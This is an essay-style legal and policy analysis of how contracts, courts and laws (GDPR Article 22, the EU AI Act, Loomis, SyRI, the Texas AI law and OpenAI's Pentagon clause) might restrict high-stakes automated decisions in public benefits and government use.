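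These safeguards are better than anything in the county office, particularly the interview, which could reveal problems with debt or housing that the model did not account for. But the findings that PPC Land reports mostly describe what advisers were told and permitted to do. They do not include how often advisers changed a classification, which would be the best measure of the model's weight. The court saw no indication that advisers would treat the result as decisive despite their instructions, but this is weaker than evidence that they had not done so.

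Better evidence may no longer have existed, because the ban also covered storing the data. The AMS therefore deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The head of the AMS said it would not revive the project and that one would probably use AI today. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court ruled out an ordinary appeal but the authority could still try an extraordinary one. A contract with a weight test should require the customer to keep its records of outputs and final results even if it has to switch off the model.

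### Who has to show that a score mattered

Courts have since disagreed about how much a person must prove before a score counts as a decision. The most generous approach is in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a ruling by a regional court in Bavaria. If a business pays a credit agency for a score, the court presumes the score significantly influenced the business's decision unless evidence shows otherwise. This is sensible because businesses seldom buy information they intend to ignore, and the applicant cannot see how they used it.

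Regulators also began to enforce the SCHUFA judgment in 2025. In September, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided a complaint from a consumer who had applied online to Unsere Wasserkraft, an electricity supplier that used scores from the credit agency KSV1870. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority barred KSV1870 from calculating and passing on his scores for use in automated decisions unless he consented. Two months later, the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case ruled that SCHUFA had to explain individually how it arrived at one loan applicant's score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

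Austria's highest administrative court has been stricter. In a case it decided on 11 June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments to customers whose scores were too low. A lower court held that the score was a decisive factor in how the company dealt with customers, so the man was entitled to an explanation.

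The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the ruling because the lower court had not identified any decision about him. A court had to find that a particular decision existed, that the score had significantly influenced it, and that the decision had affected him, not just that somebody might have used the score. The judges described this requirement as settled case law, citing their rulings since December 2025.

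The concern behind this is reasonable, since companies look up many scores that lead to nothing, and a right tied to decisions should require a decision. But it puts people in an awkward position, because they often ask for information to find out whether a score harmed them. The CJEU may have to say more, as *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) discusses a further request for a ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22.

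A contract between a supplier and an agency can avoid much of this difficulty by applying the test to a whole category of decisions, such as refusals of housing assistance. The supplier then does not need to show that the score settled one woman's claim. The contract can also use the Bayreuth presumption, so that if the agency uses the model's output in those refusals, the agency has to show that the output does not largely settle them.

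### The sentence that a risk score did not "determine"

American courts have also considered weight, but their test is much easier to pass. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could use a computer's risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied.

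Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a report with results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept the formula secret, and that the judge had relied on predictions about groups instead of sentencing him as an individual.

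The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use the score within limits. They could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They could consider it when deciding whether a person could safely serve a sentence in the community, as long as it was not the determinative factor. They also had to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence, and reports containing scores had to warn judges about the tool's weaknesses.

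Loomis's sentence met this test. The trial judge had mentioned other factors, and at a later hearing he said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, since he had the offences and the criminal record in front of him. But a judge can nearly always say this, because every criminal case has an offence and a defendant's history to list as other factors. A judge may also sincerely believe that a score made no difference when it did.

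The county could meet the same test by adding a sentence to its refusal letters: "We considered your income, household and documents as well as the risk score, and would have reached the same decision without it." The wording would be the same whether the caseworker had spent an hour on the claim or clicked through it without reading it.

The CJEU was interpreting a data protection rule, while the Wisconsin court was considering a defendant's right to due process. The courts also relied on different evidence. The CJEU looked at what banks did across many applications, and the Wisconsin court looked at what one judge said about one defendant's sentence. A customer would find it much harder to write the first kind of evidence for itself.

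### Four legal formulas for weight

Legislators and governments have tried several phrases for how much an output must matter to a decision. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Human oversight alone does not take a system out of this category, which makes the definition a test of the output's weight.

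Its weakness is the word "principal". An agency could replace one risk score with four, for income, household, residence and documents, and argue that none of them was the principal basis for a refusal. A contract that borrowed the phrase would need to count all the model's outputs together.

Colorado's 2024 AI act set a lower threshold. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as decisions on housing, jobs or loans. A factor could count as substantial if it helped make the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. An agency can check this in advance by looking at its workflow, without measuring what reviewers do. In 2026, Colorado replaced the act with a law about systems that materially influence such decisions. On the ordinary meaning of those words, the output must actually influence the decision, whereas the 2024 act required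 only that it could.

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same phrase to make an exception. The Act classes systems used in certain sensitive areas, including public benefits, as high-risk, but Article 6(3) excludes a system from that category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception covers modest tasks, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for a human assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people, so a system that scores claimants on their likelihood of overpayment would remain high-risk even if caseworkers gave the scores little weight.

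Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the widest formula, covering technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers in federal administrative decisions. That would be far too broad for a ban, since it would include a calculator used to help make a decision. It works better in the directive because the requirements increase with the decision's likely impact. Departments have relatively little to do for low-impact systems, but a person must make the final decision at the highest impact levels.

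The table applies these formulas to three ways the county caseworker might use the model, as if each law covered her office. The 2026 Colorado law would probably give results similar to those of the EU phrase.

| Formula | Model notes that the tenancy agreement is missing, and she checks | She weighs the score of 82 against the bank statements | She approves a recommended refusal in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
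| "Draws strongly" (CJEU) | Probably not covered | Depends how closely results follow scores | Covered |
| Not "determinative" (Wisconsin) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if she lists other reasons |
| "Principal basis" (US memorandum) | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, 2024) | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| "Materially influencing" (EU AI Act) | Probably not covered | Covered, because it is profiling | Covered |
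| "Assists or replaces" (Canada) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

"Principal basis" and the CJEU's test are closest to what a supplier would want from a prohibition, because they cover the one-minute approval but still allow advice that a caseworker weighs properly. The wider formulas suit lighter duties better, such as telling the claimant that the office used a model.

### One hundred flagged claims

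All these formulas raise the practical problem of finding out how much an output mattered. Suppose the county receives 1,000 housing claims. The model flags 100 of them as suspicious, and caseworkers refuse 97 of those. They also refuse 20 of the 900 unflagged claims.

| | Claims | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 117 | 11.7% |

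A flagged claim is about 44 times as likely to be refused as an unflagged one, and 83 per cent of refusals follow a flag. Caseworkers overrode only 3 per cent of flags. This resembles the finding in the SCHUFA case that a poor score almost always led to refusal. These figures give good reason to suspect that the flag determines the outcome of claims, and they would justify asking the county to explain.

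The table does not prove that the flag caused the refusals. Caseworkers who never saw the flags and carefully decided each claim from the original documents would produce the same table if 97 of the flagged claimants and 20 of the others were in fact ineligible. The flags and the refusals would match because both responded to the same facts, even though no caseworker followed a flag.

In a different hypothetical office, only 60 of the flagged claimants are ineligible, but the caseworkers see little except the flag and still refuse 97. The first row of the table is unchanged, yet at least 37 people have wrongly lost their assistance.

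To tell these cases apart, the county would have to find out what its caseworkers do without the flag. It could take 200 flagged claims and show the flag for a randomly chosen half. If caseworkers refused 97 of the 100 claims with the flag visible and 94 of the 100 with it hidden, the flag would have made little difference. If they refused 97 and 40, the flag would have raised the refusal rate by 57 percentage points. About 57 of the 97 refusals would have depended on it, assuming it never prompted a caseworker to grant a claim.

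This result would not identify which 57 claimants would have received assistance without the flag, so it could not provide the individual finding that Austria's highest administrative court requires. It would also not show that those refusals were wrong, because caseworkers without the flag might have missed real problems. An output's weight is separate from its accuracy, since an output can settle nearly every case and usually be right.

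### When good advice carries weight

The main objection to a weight test is that it would count useful advice as an automated decision. Suppose the model flags that a claimant has submitted a tenancy agreement for the wrong address. The caseworker opens the document, sees that the address is wrong, asks the claimant about it and refuses the claim when he cannot explain. Without the model she would have missed the problem, so its output caused the refusal. But it would be strange to call her decision automated when she checked everything that mattered.

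The objection becomes stronger as models improve. Caseworkers have fewer reasons to disagree with a better model, so their decisions will follow its outputs more closely. A supplier that banned every output with a large effect on decisions would limit its customers to uses where the model made little difference.

One response sorts uses by how close they come to the final decision. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, places archiving and organising specialist information at the preparatory end. It treats filtering information and assessing risk as decision support, and drafting a complete official decision as replacing the decision. It argues that the closer a use is to the formal act, the more likely its output is to guide the result significantly. This is a helpful first guide for an agency, but it can miss an important early output,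 as in the housing claim, where the model was only filtering information when it misdescribed the cousin's payment.

A better reply distinguishes an output that tells the caseworker where to look from one that she accepts as the answer. In the tenancy case, she could delete the model's note from the file and the refusal would still rest on the agreement and the claimant's failure to explain it. In the one-minute refusal, deleting the note would leave only the words "possible undeclared income", which came from the model. Supporters can therefore narrow the test so that an output settles a decision when the result depends on accepting the output itself, without any evidence checked by a person.

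This resembles Wisconsin's requirement that other factors independently support the sentence, and it would fail in the same way if the caseworker could satisfy it by listing factors afterwards. The evidence has to be something she examined before she decided, such as the agreement or a note of her call to the claimant.

The narrower test still covers some accurate advice. If a caseworker refuses a claim because of a well-tested score that is right 97 times in 100, without checking anything, the score has determined the refusal. Supporters are right to accept this consequence where the stakes are high. The three claimants the score gets wrong probably have circumstances the model handles badly, and they need somebody to look beyond the score. The restriction need not apply to a recommendation to grant a claim, or to a reminder that helps the claimant complete it.

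An agency could also game the measurement. If the supplier judges weight by how often refusals follow flags, managers could tell caseworkers to reverse one flag in ten, whatever is in the file. The refusal rate after a flag would fall to about 90 per cent, and some claimants would win or lose by chance. A reversal should therefore count as evidence of independent judgment only if the file shows what finding led the caseworker to disagree.

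## The view that some uses should be barred whoever signs

Under each test so far, an agency can keep its system by changing how staff review its output. The county could add a caseworker, give her more time, or show that refusals don't simply follow the model's flags. On a fourth view, some systems should play no part in a decision about a person, however the agency staffs it. A contract would name those uses and prohibit them even with human review.

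### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that rely on people to oversee these algorithms. He concludes that people mostly cannot do the oversight these rules require. More relevant here, he also concludes that the promise of a human reviewer helps agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. If a council worries that a risk score is often wrong, officials can reply that a caseworker will catch the errors, and nobody has to show that the score is good enough to use.

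Green thinks that a system which needs frequent correction has a problem. If officials distrust a score because it is inaccurate or leaves out something the decision requires, such as the claimant's own account of a payment, they should improve it or stop using it. He applies this to the Wisconsin court ruling that let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show it to a judge who may use it only to confirm what he would have decided anyway.

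Human review also shifts blame to the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigation was poor, but the officers had not chosen the system. The county's caseworker would be in a similar position if her managers bought a bad model and then disciplined her for approving its refusals.

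A perfect reviewer could only correct wrong outputs, and a system can be objectionable even when its outputs are right. If a city ranks residents by how much they volunteer and cuts services to those at the bottom, an accurate ranking is no better than an inaccurate one. Green adds that good review would make such a system harder to oppose.

He would therefore make the agency justify the system before using it. The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that nobody should permit it. If not, it would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. Calculating a benefit from verified income needs little judgment, so a well-tested program could do most of it. Deciding whether a cousin's payment counts as income needs more judgment, and an untested model should have no part in it. If the agency wants staff to use software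 when making decisions, it would have to show by experiment that they decide better with it than without it.

The agency would then publish its reasons and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar recommendation to US states in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). It thinks many states have moved on to deciding how to use AI without settling whether they should.

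This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the burden is heavy. A small county may have nobody who can run the experiments, and its existing manual process never had to pass them. Approval can also become a formality, like the caseworker's review of a refusal, if a council votes on a 200-page report after five minutes of discussion.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain practices, including social scoring, since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the social scoring ban applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads or could lead to worse treatment. That treatment must also be unjustified, out of proportion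 to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

In one example from the guidelines, a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness using data such as late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day, and withdraws benefits from those who score badly. A welfare agency would also break the rule if it estimated fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or a claimant's behaviour on social platforms, but it could lawfully use data relevant to the benefit. The county's score of 82 would probably be permissible if it drew only on payslips, bank statements and tax records, and if the county treated people fairly when using it.

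According to the European Commission, an authority can break the ban on social scoring even when an official considers additional facts before deciding. The ban is therefore firmer than a review requirement, because good review is no defence. But the AI's score must still play "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision. An agency accused of social scoring could argue that its officials barely looked at the score, and the supplier would need the same kind of evidence as before.

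Under the guidelines, singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough to count as unfavourable treatment, even if the inspector finds nothing and the person loses no money. By that standard, the Dutch parents suffered unfavourable treatment when a model picked out their childcare claims for checking, before any official opened their files.

These elements could help define OpenAI's red line, whose only example of a high-stakes automated decision is "social credit". A Pentagon contract would have to write them out, since the AI Act excludes military and national security uses and does not bind a US government department. But a clause limited to social scoring would leave out most of the decisions that worry people, such as a model wrongly refusing someone housing assistance on the basis of a bank statement.

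### Predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act also bans systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based *solely* on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. "Solely" here refers to the basis for the prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to whether a human took part in the decision. An officer's approval therefore doesn't make such a prediction lawful if the officer adds no facts to it.

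The Act makes an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police who suspect two men of planning a robbery because the men discussed buying guns online may use AI to analyse the movements of their cars. But police may not start with a model that picks out likely terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, and then ask an officer to agree. The European Commission says that any other element an authority relies on to avoid the ban must be "real, substantial and meaningful".

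A contract could use the same structure outside criminal law. It might permit a model to help investigate a claimant for fraud only after an official has recorded a specific fact that gives grounds for suspicion, such as a payslip from an employer the claimant never mentioned. Whether the record came first is easier to check than whether somebody thought hard about a score, because it only requires comparing the dates of the record and the model's output.

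The ban covers only predictions about individuals, so police can still use a model to forecast burglaries by district. It excludes administrative offences, so an agency might call suspected benefit fraud an "irregularity" to avoid the ban, although EU courts can disregard that label. Under the guidelines, a judge may also consult a risk tool when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Anthropic's policy is stricter than EU law here because it forbids customers to use the company's models even to suggest whom to detain.

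### Texas bans scoring, if the agency means it

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars government bodies from using AI for social scoring. It uses much of the EU's wording about unrelated settings and disproportionate treatment, and also covers scores that may infringe a constitutional or legal right. The ban has no exception for human review.

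The Texas ban applies only if the agency uses the system "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" or something similar. A housing office that fed late library books into its model could say it intended to predict overpayments. An intent test suits a law aimed at deliberate schemes, but most of the failures in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands came from officials who thought they were recovering public money. A supplier that copied the Texas wording into a contract would have to prove what the customer's officials intended.

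Enforcement is also weak. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and a person an agency has scored cannot sue under the law. The agency first gets 60 days to correct the violation, and the attorney general cannot sue if it does so and documents the change. Penalties for a violation that cannot be corrected run from $80,000 to $200,000. The law also overrides local rules on the use of AI, so a Texas city might not be able to adopt a process like the one in Cambridge for AI systems. It does not mention limits in a supplier's contract, so those may be one of the few ways left to set a stricter rule for a Texas county.

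### SyRI and the risk model nobody could inspect

A court can reach a similar result without a statutory ban. Civil rights groups and two private citizens sued the Dutch state over Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a system that authorities used to look for benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court struck down the law behind it in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

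SyRI linked files from several authorities, covering up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefits. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, such as two people who claimed to live apart but appeared to share an address. If the total passed a fixed threshold, analysts at a government inspectorate reviewed the case and removed false matches. The ministry then sent the participating authorities a "risk report" that marked the person as worth investigating. The government told the court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

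The state kept the warning signs, the model and the threshold secret, because people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid them. It did not have to tell people that a report about them existed. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion into private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. But they held that the law did not strike the fair balance that Article 8 requires, because nobody outside could verify how the system worked, including whether it linked risk to poverty or an immigrant background.

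The claimants had also argued that SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22. The state replied that people checked its results and that a report could never be the only basis for a penalty. The court did not need to settle whether Article 22 applied. It found the analysts' check an insufficient safeguard because the public could not see how the analysts made the final selection either.

SyRI therefore supports part of Green's argument. The government had put people into the process, and the system still failed for a reason unrelated to how carefully they worked. But The Hague District Court objected to this law in its current form and did not rule out all fraud scoring by the state. A system with a published model and notice to the people affected might have passed. A supplier could turn the ruling into a contract condition that bars a customer from using a risk score against someone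 if the customer is unwilling to explain that score to a court.

### Where high stakes begin

A short list of banned practices can define each one separately, but a general ban on high-stakes automated decisions needs a rule for which decisions count. The two common ways of writing that rule fail in different cases.

Article 22's phrase "similarly significant" sets an effects test. Under the European guidance that the Hague District Court relied on, the effects must be important enough to deserve attention. The decision must be able to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at its most extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. An effects test can cover a use that nobody thought of when the parties signed, but it also leaves the customer to judge initially whether its own decision is important enough to be restricted.

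A list of fields gives more certainty. OpenAI's usage policies contain one, and Annex III of the AI Act names eight fields, including employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement and migration. Within each field, it lists specific uses, such as evaluating whether someone is eligible for public assistance. The Act attaches duties to these high-risk uses rather than banning them. The list of uses is exhaustive, so a harmful use missing from it is not covered until the EU amends the list.

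The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, contain two ideas worth copying. A provider cannot make a system low-risk by requiring a person to take part, because that doesn't change what the system is for. And AI components that jointly influence a decision count as one system, so a county couldn't avoid the rule by having one model summarise the bank statements, another score the summary and a third draft the refusal. However, the Act's test depends on the purpose the provider intended. A contract should instead apply to what the customer does with the system, since the supplier of a general-purpose model may never have intended it to assess housing claims.

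US federal policy combines the methods. The budget office's memorandum M-25-21 defines high-impact AI by its effects, and also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact unless an agency shows otherwise for a particular use. This combination is the best of the three structures for a contract because the parties can list the decisions they know about and use the effects test for the rest. Four hard cases show which questions the definition still leaves open.

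**A flag that opens an investigation.** The Dutch judges held that a risk report significantly affected a person even if no investigation followed. The authorities could keep the report for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The German commentary on Article 22, by contrast, treats some early selection as too minor to count. The difference lies largely in what the flag leads to. A flag should count as high-stakes if the agency keeps it on the person's record, shares it with another authority, holds up a payment because of it, or uses it to start a home visit or formal interview. A flag need not count if it only prompts a caseworker to open a file and she deletes it when she finds nothing.

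A freeze on assistance payments should count as high-stakes as soon as it causes someone to miss a payment she was due to receive. If a woman's assistance is due on the first of the month and her rent on the third, a ten-day freeze can put her in arrears before the caseworker looks at the file. The length of the freeze is therefore a poor measure, though an agency could cite it to argue that the freeze has no prolonged impact.

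Suppose a model flags 40,000 overpayments of $45 each. No single debt looks significant, but together they come to $1.8 million. If a fifth are wrong, 8,000 people will be asked for money they don't owe. Hardly any will spend a day gathering payslips to save $45, so small debts may be less likely to be corrected than large ones. An effects test applied to one letter at a time misses this problem, and a minimum amount would give the agency a reason to split larger debts. It is simpler to put the recovery of benefit debts on the list, whatever the sum.

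Assigning someone a place in a queue should count as a high-stakes decision when waiting could make her lose what she applied for, or her home, job or safety in the meantime. If 2,000 families apply for 300 flats, the family in place 301 gets no flat that year, although nobody has refused it. The order hardly matters when an office answers every claim within a week.

| Case | Effects test alone | List of fields alone | Both, with the rules above |
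|---|---|---|---|
| Flag that opens an investigation | Disputed | Depends whether the list names checks as well as awards | Covered if recorded, shared, or followed by a freeze, visit or formal interview |
| Frozen payment | Disputed if short | Covered if the list names suspension | Covered from the first missed payment |
| Many small debts | Probably not covered | Covered if the list names debt recovery | Covered whatever the amount |
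| Place in a queue | Depends what the wait costs | Usually unclear | Covered if waiting could cost the person the benefit, or her home, job or safety |

These rules add detail to the broad definition, under which a decision is high-stakes if it seriously affects an identifiable person. Decisions on the contract's list count as high-stakes automatically, and the customer must check whether any other decision meets the definition. Steps taken against the same person count together, and a temporary step counts if the harm occurs before the review.

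### A machine that may grant but not refuse

A ban on every automated decision within that boundary would also stop software from approving clearly valid claims. An asymmetric rule avoids this by letting the software approve a claim or queue it for a person, but never refuse it. Anthropic's exemption for wholly favourable recommendations works similarly. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the idea to humanitarian aid, using a model to rank households for review in a system that "may not reject anyone on its own".

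The rule requires a person to decide refusals, reductions and suspensions because wrongly refusing assistance can do more harm than wrongly granting it. If the county wrongly grants a month of assistance, it loses some money and may recover it. If it wrongly refuses, the claimant may lose her flat, and she has to discover the mistake herself. An agency can check much of its compliance by confirming from its workflow that a person decided every refusal, reduction or suspension before it was issued. The rule still needs a standard for that person's review, or a caseworker's one-minute approvals will satisfy it.

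An asymmetric rule should allow queues for assistance, such as those that send a doubtful claim to a caseworker who may grant it. It should treat queues for investigation as adverse when they meet the conditions above, because being sent to a fraud team is a burden on a family.

A harder problem arises when there isn't enough money for everybody. Suppose the county can fund 500 households and 650 eligible ones apply. The model approves 450 on the first day because their payslips are regular and their documents complete. The other 200 have irregular work or informal tenancies, so they wait for a caseworker, who has money left for only 50 of them. The software refuses nobody, yet 150 eligible households get nothing, all from the group whose circumstances it handles worst.

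The European Commission recognises the same effect in its guidelines on social scoring, where preferential treatment for some people, such as priority for housing, can count as unfavourable treatment of others. Resources are scarce in Nowak's setting too, since his model has to plan within a fixed budget. A person may veto the model's choices, but an official who works down a ranked list until the money runs out will never open the files near the bottom. The model has so far been trained only on synthetic data, so there is no evidence yet of how officials would use it.

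The asymmetric rule suits entitlements, where approving one person takes nothing from the next. When flats or funds are limited, approving one applicant partly means refusing another, so the contract should treat the ranking as an adverse decision. The agency could hold back part of the budget until staff have read the files that take longer, and have staff check a sample of applications from below the cut-off. Where applicants have equal claims, it could use a lottery, if the law allows.

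### What a ban gives up

Opponents of bans point out that officials also make mistakes and that slow decisions harm claimants. Green himself cites research in which algorithms predicted outcomes more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If a good model could find people who qualify for help, banning it would harm them, though no list of automation's victims would include them.

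Togo's Novissi programme used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29 per cent of households for cash payments. According to Nowak, it missed 53 per cent of the households it should have reached. Banning the phone model for that error rate would have left the government with geographic methods that would have missed more, between 55 and 67 per cent. A household survey method might have missed only 37 per cent, but it needed a national register that Togo did not have.

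If a supplier had barred all machine ranking for public aid, between 2 and 14 more of every 100 eligible households would have gone without money. The asymmetric rule would not have solved this either, because the budget was limited. It would have been better to allow the ranking, publish its basis, and give the people it missed a way to apply.

Defenders of bans have two replies. Green argues that declining to use an algorithm doesn't oblige a government to keep its current process. A county with a backlog could simplify its forms or stop asking for documents it already holds. This is true, though if those changes were easy, the county might have made them already. The stronger reply is that some uses remain objectionable even if they make decisions more accurate. Late library books might help predict who will miss a rent payment, but a resident could still reasonably object to losing her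 housing assistance because of them. Similarly, a person's nationality and type of car do not become grounds for suspicion just because a model finds a correlation.

The objection therefore works against a ban on all models in public benefits, but not against a short list of banned uses. That list should include scoring people on conduct unrelated to the programme and predicting individual crime from a profile alone. Green's demand for evidence in advance suits other high-stakes uses better than an outright ban, because it would allow a system like Togo's if the evidence showed that it did better than the realistic alternative.

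Green would leave final approval to the public or an elected body. If a supplier and an agency settle the list between themselves, they skip that step, and the supplier may forbid a use that a council has debated and approved.

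## The view that public law, not the supplier, should set the limit

The fifth view holds that legislatures and courts should decide what a government may do to people, and that a company selling the government an AI model should allow any lawful use. On this view, if a council votes in public for a lawful fraud-scoring system, its AI supplier should not forbid it. An all-lawful-purposes clause in the contract requires the supplier to allow any lawful use. The US government sought such clauses from several suppliers in 2026, and some of the wording is now public.

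The first argument for this view is accountability. If the county wrongly refuses the woman housing assistance, she can appeal, sue, ask for the records and vote against the people who run the county. She has no such power over the company whose usage policy governs the model, and may not know which company it is. Suppliers can also relax their limits for particular customers, as Anthropic does for some governments, and claimants have no say in that.

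People who welcome the limits suppliers set now might dislike the limits they set later. A supplier that can forbid a county to automate benefit refusals with its model could also forbid the county to use the model to collect a tax the supplier opposes or to audit the supplier's accounts.

Agencies also need terms that stay the same from one supplier to the next. If the county summarised files with Google's model, got recommendations from Anthropic's and kept OpenAI's as a backup, it would have to meet three different standards of human involvement for the same claim. Suppliers also change their terms when it suits them. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought new usage policies into force in November 2026, while a county may need years to buy a system and train its staff. A single public rule would let the county design its process once.

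A supplier may demand something the customer cannot lawfully give. Arkansas, for example, could not lawfully have met a requirement to give reviewers authority to change the result, because the programme's federal funders had ruled out professional discretion.

Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to private companies making decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". She counts setting the guardrails on a state's military use of a model among those decisions, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

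### What OpenAI's Pentagon clause prohibits

OpenAI published an extract from its February contract with the Pentagon alongside its three red lines. The extract lets the department use the model "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. It also bars using the model to "assume other high-stakes decisions", but only those that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities".

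To *assume* a decision is to take it over. If an official still signs, the department can argue that the model has not assumed the decision, no matter how little the official read.

The word *high-stakes* can only narrow the clause further. Without it, the clause would bar the model from taking any decision that a person must approve. Its inclusion lets the department hand over those with low stakes, and the extract does not define where high stakes begin. The word *other* raises a smaller doubt. It follows a ban on directing weapons, so a government lawyer could argue that it limits the clause to similar decisions, such as those made in combat, and excludes the dismissal of a civilian employee. That reading seems strained, but the extract does not rule it out.

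*Approval* is a low standard, because a caseworker who clicks through 420 refusals a day has approved every one. She must be given the file and time to read it only if the underlying law or policy requires this.

The last four words, *under the same authorities*, most naturally refer to the law, regulation and department policy mentioned earlier in the sentence. On that reading, the clause requires a person only where another rule already does, and the model may decide alone everywhere else. Repeating the requirement in the contract still has some value, because it gives OpenAI a contractual ground to object if the department breaks its own rule. OpenAI says it could end the contract over a violation.

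The published red line, by contrast, rules out "high-stakes automated decisions" whether or not the law requires anyone's approval. The table shows how both texts apply to four high-stakes decisions.

| Decision | Published red line | Signed clause |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires an official's approval, and the model decides alone | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| The law requires an official's approval, and she approves in one minute without reading the file | Depends whether the decision still counts as automated | Probably permitted |
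| No law or policy requires a person's approval, and the model decides alone | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Department policy required approval until the department withdrew the policy last month, and the model now decides alone | Prohibited | Permitted, unless the contract preserves the old policy |

It can be hard to establish whether a rule requires human approval, as the disagreement between Michigan's agency and the Labor Department showed. Under a clause like the Pentagon's, a supplier that objected to MiDAS would first have had to show that a rule required such approval. In Australia, the clause might never have applied, because the law lets a computer program's decision count as an official's.

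Besides this clause, OpenAI runs its own safety software on the system, and its July principles go further than the contract wording. But in the published wording, the department promises only to follow rules that already bind it. When the two sides amended the contract on 2 March, they added wording on domestic surveillance and announced no change to the wording on high-stakes decisions.

### The dispute over whether the contract froze the law

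The last row of the table depends on whether the clause refers to the law at the time of signing or at the time the department uses the model. In its announcement, OpenAI said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. A user on X asked whether the department also read "applicable law" that way. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that OpenAI had "intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

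Howard and Versweyveld (2026) reply in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not achieve this. They rely mainly on two Supreme Court cases and a doctrine about government contracts.

In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had given a couple free passes for life in 1871 to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the railroad stopped honouring them. The Court ruled for the railroad because nobody can enforce a contract that a later law has made illegal, even if the contract was valid when made. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that "lawful" refers to the law in force when the contract is performed.

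*United States v. Winstar* (1996) arose from the savings and loan crisis. Regulators had encouraged healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment, which Congress abolished in 1989. The contracts required the institutions to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations, wording close to the Pentagon contract's "consistent with applicable law". According to Howard and Versweyveld, the Court read this requirement as a duty to obey new laws as they took effect, not as a promise that the old ones would stay.

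Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable when its public and general acts, such as a new statute, affect its own contracts. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that the doctrine is "inherent in every government contract". Some international investment agreements use freezing clauses to preserve the law as it stood at signing. Because of the doctrine, Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce even an express freezing clause in a government contract. The experts they consulted had never seen one in US government procurement.

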